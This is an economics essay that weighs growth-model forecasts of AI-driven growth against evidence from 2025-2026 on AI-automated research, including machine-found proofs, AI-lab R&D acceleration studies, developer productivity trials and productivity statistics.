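*Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, gives a simple version of the argument. If λ is 1 and β is 0.1, automating 10% of research jobs is enough to make growth explode. If β is about 3, as Bloom and colleagues found, automating every research job would not be enough. This agrees with the result for automating research alone in the model of Aghion and colleagues.

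The verdict depends heavily on what Almeida and colleagues leave out. They put artificial general intelligence in "the realms of science fiction" and therefore study only the automation of ideas, while people go on producing most goods. This matters because, in Korinek and Suh's model, the more of production machines do, the less automated research it takes to make growth explode. Assuming that people would go on producing most goods was a defensible simplification in January 2024, but it is a weak basis for calling an explosion unlikely, because it excludes the circumstances in which growth models most readily produce one.

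Their review of the evidence also suggests that nobody knows which parameter values are likely. Klüppel and Knott, who measured research productivity more directly than Bloom and colleagues, found that past discoveries make new ones slightly easier, which would put β a little below zero. But they also estimated λ at about −0.1, meaning that additional researchers get in each other's way so much that total discovery falls. Taken literally, these estimates imply that 50% more research effort would lower TFP by about 0.4% over ten years. Klüppel and Knott blame the way firms and universities organise research. The OECD website's summary warns that AI could make such problems worse, for example by producing more results that nobody can reproduce.

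Most of this debate doesn't matter for a ten-year forecast. Almeida and colleagues ask whether AI can make the growth of ideas accelerate indefinitely, but research can raise output by 4% or even 49% in a decade without such acceleration. They also find that explosive growth might occur in the very short run if the flow of ideas from AI temporarily exceeds its long-run rate.

### What separates low forecasts from high ones

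*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to their different views on weak links. This difference explains much of Jones and Tonetti's disagreement with the leaders of AI companies, but not the low institutional forecasts. Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate would rise only to about 0.72% if tasks were easy to substitute for one another.

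Four assumptions do most of the work, and forecasters can hold them in almost any combination:

| Assumption | Cautious version | Bolder version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many tasks AI takes over, and how much it saves | Acemoglu: TFP up 0.66% in ten years | Aghion and Bunel: up 6.8% |
| How easily tasks substitute for one another | Elasticity of 0.25: perfect cognitive work adds 14% to output | Elasticity of 0.75: it adds 238% |
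| Whether output buys more AI workers | No: growth stays near 2% a year | Yes, in every task: 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's model |
| How much AI adds to research | Up 50%: TFP up 0.6% to 4.1% in ten years | Up tenfold: up 10% to 49% |

The first row accounts for most of the spread among the institutions' estimates. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with those of Aghion and Bunel would change the ten-year result more than keeping his inputs and adding a 50% improvement in research. The ease of substitution becomes important only once AI transforms a large part of the economy. Reinvestment matters most when AI can do nearly everything without human help, as it eventually can in GATE.

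Research can matter earlier than reinvestment, because AI could do most computer-based research without doing most jobs. If AI raised research effort tenfold over the next decade while people still did most other work, total factor productivity would rise by 10%, even with a five-year delay. That is more than the 7% rise in world GDP that Goldman Sachs forecasts from all of AI's effects on existing work.

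## How far AI had automated research by late 2026

When Acemoglu published his estimate in 2024, he thought AI was unlikely to transform science within ten years. Less than three years later, AI systems had proved several famous conjectures in mathematics and were writing most of the code at leading AI companies. AI can do some kinds of research with little help. There is much less evidence that research as a whole has sped up, and almost none that faster research has affected the wider economy.

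Growth models need three facts about automated research: how much of the work machines do, how much progress the extra effort produces (λ and β), and how long a discovery takes to affect output. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns the first.

### Proofs in mathematics and computer science

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A computer has checked the proof.

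That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years if an agent's hour counts as much as a person's. An agent's hour probably counts for less, since many of the agents must have duplicated each other's work, the effect that a λ below 1 describes. But no university could put 10,000 mathematicians on one problem for half a week.

The agents did nearly all the searching, while people chose the problem and built the system. People may also have supplied the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people did more of the research than one would infer from the 88 hours, because finding a promising approach is often the hardest part.

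Two months later, an AI research system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about quantum computers. The system, built by the startup Physical Superintelligence and running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). People had stated the conjecture precisely years earlier, and experts worked through the proof afterwards to understand it, but no one else had managed to prove it.

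Neither result will necessarily raise output. Aircraft designers solve the Navier–Stokes equations approximately on computers, and their methods work as well as they did before the proof. According to the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. That may save researchers a fruitless search for such a speedup, but it doesn't give firms a new product. Pure mathematics has sometimes become valuable, as number theory did in encryption, but usually after far more than ten years.

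Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate because its problems are precise, nobody has to run an experiment, and a computer can check the answer. Chemists have none of these advantages. The proofs therefore show that Acemoglu was too cautious about what AI could do in science by 2034, but they provide little evidence about his main concern, productivity.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

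Progress in AI research feeds back into research more directly, because better software can immediately do more of the work. Google DeepMind examined its own progress in October 2026, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

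AI was already writing most of Google's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

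Suppose AI did 12% of all research work alone and instantly, and researchers moved to the remaining tasks. If research tasks substitute for one another as poorly as Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks in the whole economy, research effort would rise by roughly 20%. The true figure could be lower, because coding is only part of research and the changes that need no supervision are probably the simple ones. It could also be higher, because AI helps with the other 88% too. Either way, an effect of this size would be hard to see in an index that also depends on computing power.

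AI could have contributed even though the index held steady. Chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law at a constant pace, and AI research may be getting harder in the same way. Without help from AI, Google DeepMind's progress might have slowed. Outsiders could tell only if they knew how fast the company's staff and its computing for experiments had grown.

In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models. This account and the October report could both be true if AI had taken over important steps without speeding up the whole process, or if much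 had changed in a few weeks. The October report deserves more weight because it at least compares progress with a trend. Neither estimates how much slower the laboratory would be without AI.

### OpenAI's loss curve

The most striking sign of acceleration is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki proposed that companies use this measure to agree on common limits to AI progress.

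*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months to November (0.12) than in the previous three years (0.07). Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown instead.

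This has a more ordinary possible explanation than AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. gw's default explanation is that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used computing power that it had been unable to exploit before.

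The timing supports gw. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a backlog of unused improvements is plausible. The post raises two possible problems with the measurement. The graph may not correct for changes in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces, and the sample of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the post doubts it.

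Even an accurate loss curve describes only part of AI progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

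The mismatch was reversed in 2026, when the prediction loss of OpenAI's models broke from its trend but two broader indices of capability did not. METR published a note on 5 December suggesting that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra text they generate while working on a problem (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

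For a growth model, the loss curve shows how fast one part of AI technology improved. It doesn't show the returns to research, because OpenAI published no matching record of research effort. The next year of data should help distinguish between the explanations. If the improvement came from a backlog, the backlog would run out and the curve would flatten. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of algorithmic breakthroughs as early as 2027. In that case, the loss would keep falling quickly.

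### Anthropic's acceleration and an earlier one

METR also examined Anthropic, which gave it unusually close access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to interpret that evidence.

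The published part includes a chart of capability scores, which outsiders have tried to explain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the scores fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The models' size alone could explain the jump. The faster progress afterwards is what one would expect if Anthropic's staff used Mythos in their own research, but the chart has so few points that many different lines would fit them.

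The same pattern could have a cause other than AI agents. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 and since continued, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) notes that Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025. Nobody credits AI agents with the first acceleration, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The second may therefore have come from the same improvement in training, which reached Anthropic a year later.

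Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability began rising two to three times as fast around when reasoning models arrived. Scores on the fourth, a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, did not accelerate. One good idea from human researchers can evidently double the pace of progress for a time, so faster progress is weak evidence that AI has started to do the research.

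### Tests of developers and AI researchers

Experiments can separate AI's effect from other changes in a laboratory. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from software projects they knew well and allowed AI tools on about half the tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

In METR's newer data, available by February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. Many participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the largest gains. It tested tools from late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

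The gap between belief and measurement in the first trial matters because companies often rely on what their staff tell them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. This last problem also affects the figure of 9% per point of capability that Cunningham, Althoff and co-authors derived from engineers' reports.

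The amount of code produced is another imperfect measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry on *Notes*, METR's page of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

The answer depends on how far extra code can make up for shortages of other things. Suppose coding is a third of research and everything else stays the same:

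| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Research output with eight times the code |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times |

The extra code may also be worth less than the old code. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests on a well-known benchmark.

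A more direct test is whether AI can make a discovery. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval. They asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The models ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

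The difference between the tasks may explain why this result seems inconsistent with the proofs. Agents working on a mathematical conjecture know exactly what to look for, and a proof checker can reject every failed attempt. The agents in InnovationEval had to decide which ideas were worth an expensive experiment and then interpret noisy results. The evaluation covers only one technique so far, so 15% is a poor guide to AI research in general, but it suggests that AI does a much smaller share of the research than of the coding.

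That share is likely to rise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Kwa's deliberately simple model, published in February 2026, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032. That date depends on a few uncertain parameters, but it falls within Acemoglu's ten-year forecast period.

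### Science outside the AI companies

Scientists in other fields also use AI heavily. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found AI helps researchers much less in the laboratory than at their desks. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI halves the rest, a team can finish a third more projects. Even if AI did all the desk work instantly, the team could only double its output. The share of laboratory work that machines can do therefore matters more than further improvements in AI's reading and writing.

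Scientists who use AI publish more, but that may not mean science advances faster. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied 41 million natural science papers. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. Part of that gap must come from differences between the researchers who choose to use AI and those who don't, and much of the AI in the study was older machine learning rather than chatbots. The range of topics also shrank by almost 5%, as AI drew researchers towards subjects with plenty of data. If they crowd into the same subjects, they will duplicate more of each other's work, which would lower λ just as AI raises research effort.

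Drug development shows how long the delay before use can be. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the target for a drug against lung scarring and to design the molecule, rentosertib. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for further testing took only about 18 months. The company published the results of a mid-stage trial in 2025, around six years after the project began. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive. AI shortened the search for a drug, but most of the six years went on steps that it did little to speed up.

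Patents are even less informative for now. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after it is filed, so most applications published by December 2026 were filed before mid-2025. Applications also name only human inventors, so patent counts can't show what share of the work AI did.

### Productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026).

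These figures are evidence against any claim that automated research has already transformed the economy, but they can't show how much research has sped up. Even if every discovery had been used immediately, a 50% improvement in research at the start of 2026 would have added only half a percentage point to that year's TFP growth, which is within normal year-to-year variation. If discoveries took five years to be used, the effect would not appear before 2031. Output per hour is also an imprecise guide to TFP, because it rises when firms buy more equipment, as they did during the AI investment boom.

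### How to detect the feedback loop

Evidence of the loop would have to come from AI companies first, because their discoveries become useful in weeks rather than years. The important measurement is how the pace of progress changes when AI improves and everything else stays the same, so a high share of AI-written code wouldn't be enough evidence.

Suppose a company keeps its human staff and its chips constant and measures how long its software takes to double in efficiency. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 1. In the first two rows, AI does all the research and becomes more productive as the software improves. In the third row, research effort stays fixed.

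| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop operates, β = 0.75 | 12 months | 10 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Loop operates, β = 1.25 | 12 months | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| No loop, β = 0.75 | 12 months | 20 | 34 | 57 |

In the second row, the loop is too weak to accelerate progress, but progress slows far less than it would without the loop. Someone looking only for acceleration would miss this effect. Real companies keep adding staff and chips, which also shortens the doubling times, so they would have to publish those inputs as well for anyone to isolate the loop's effect.

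Outsiders already have estimates of the normal pace of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. But in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and data from different years. They found that from 2019 to 2025 better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models only 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling only about every 13 months. The returns to automated research would then depend heavily on whether AI can produce better data, not just better algorithms.

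The slower pace may partly reflect the size of the models Patel and Han trained. Some algorithms help a lot in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones, so a company that keeps building larger models can mistake the benefits of size for progress in research. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this error is small if companies compare algorithms every few months, which he guesses they do. He asks them to publish the measurements.

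An experiment could isolate the effect of better AI on the speed of research. A company could assign some research teams its newest model and others last year's, give them equal computing budgets, and compare their discoveries after several months. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the advantage was growing. Existing trials mostly time individual programming tasks, and faster programming may not lead to more discoveries.

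Detecting the loop in the wider economy will take longer. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models increased the rate of discovery. Records of new drugs, materials and industrial processes would be more useful for a growth forecast, if they showed when each discovery was made and when firms first used it. TFP should rise first in the industries that use the discoveries. The full loop, in which that extra output pays for further research, is very unlikely to show up in the statistics before the 2030s.
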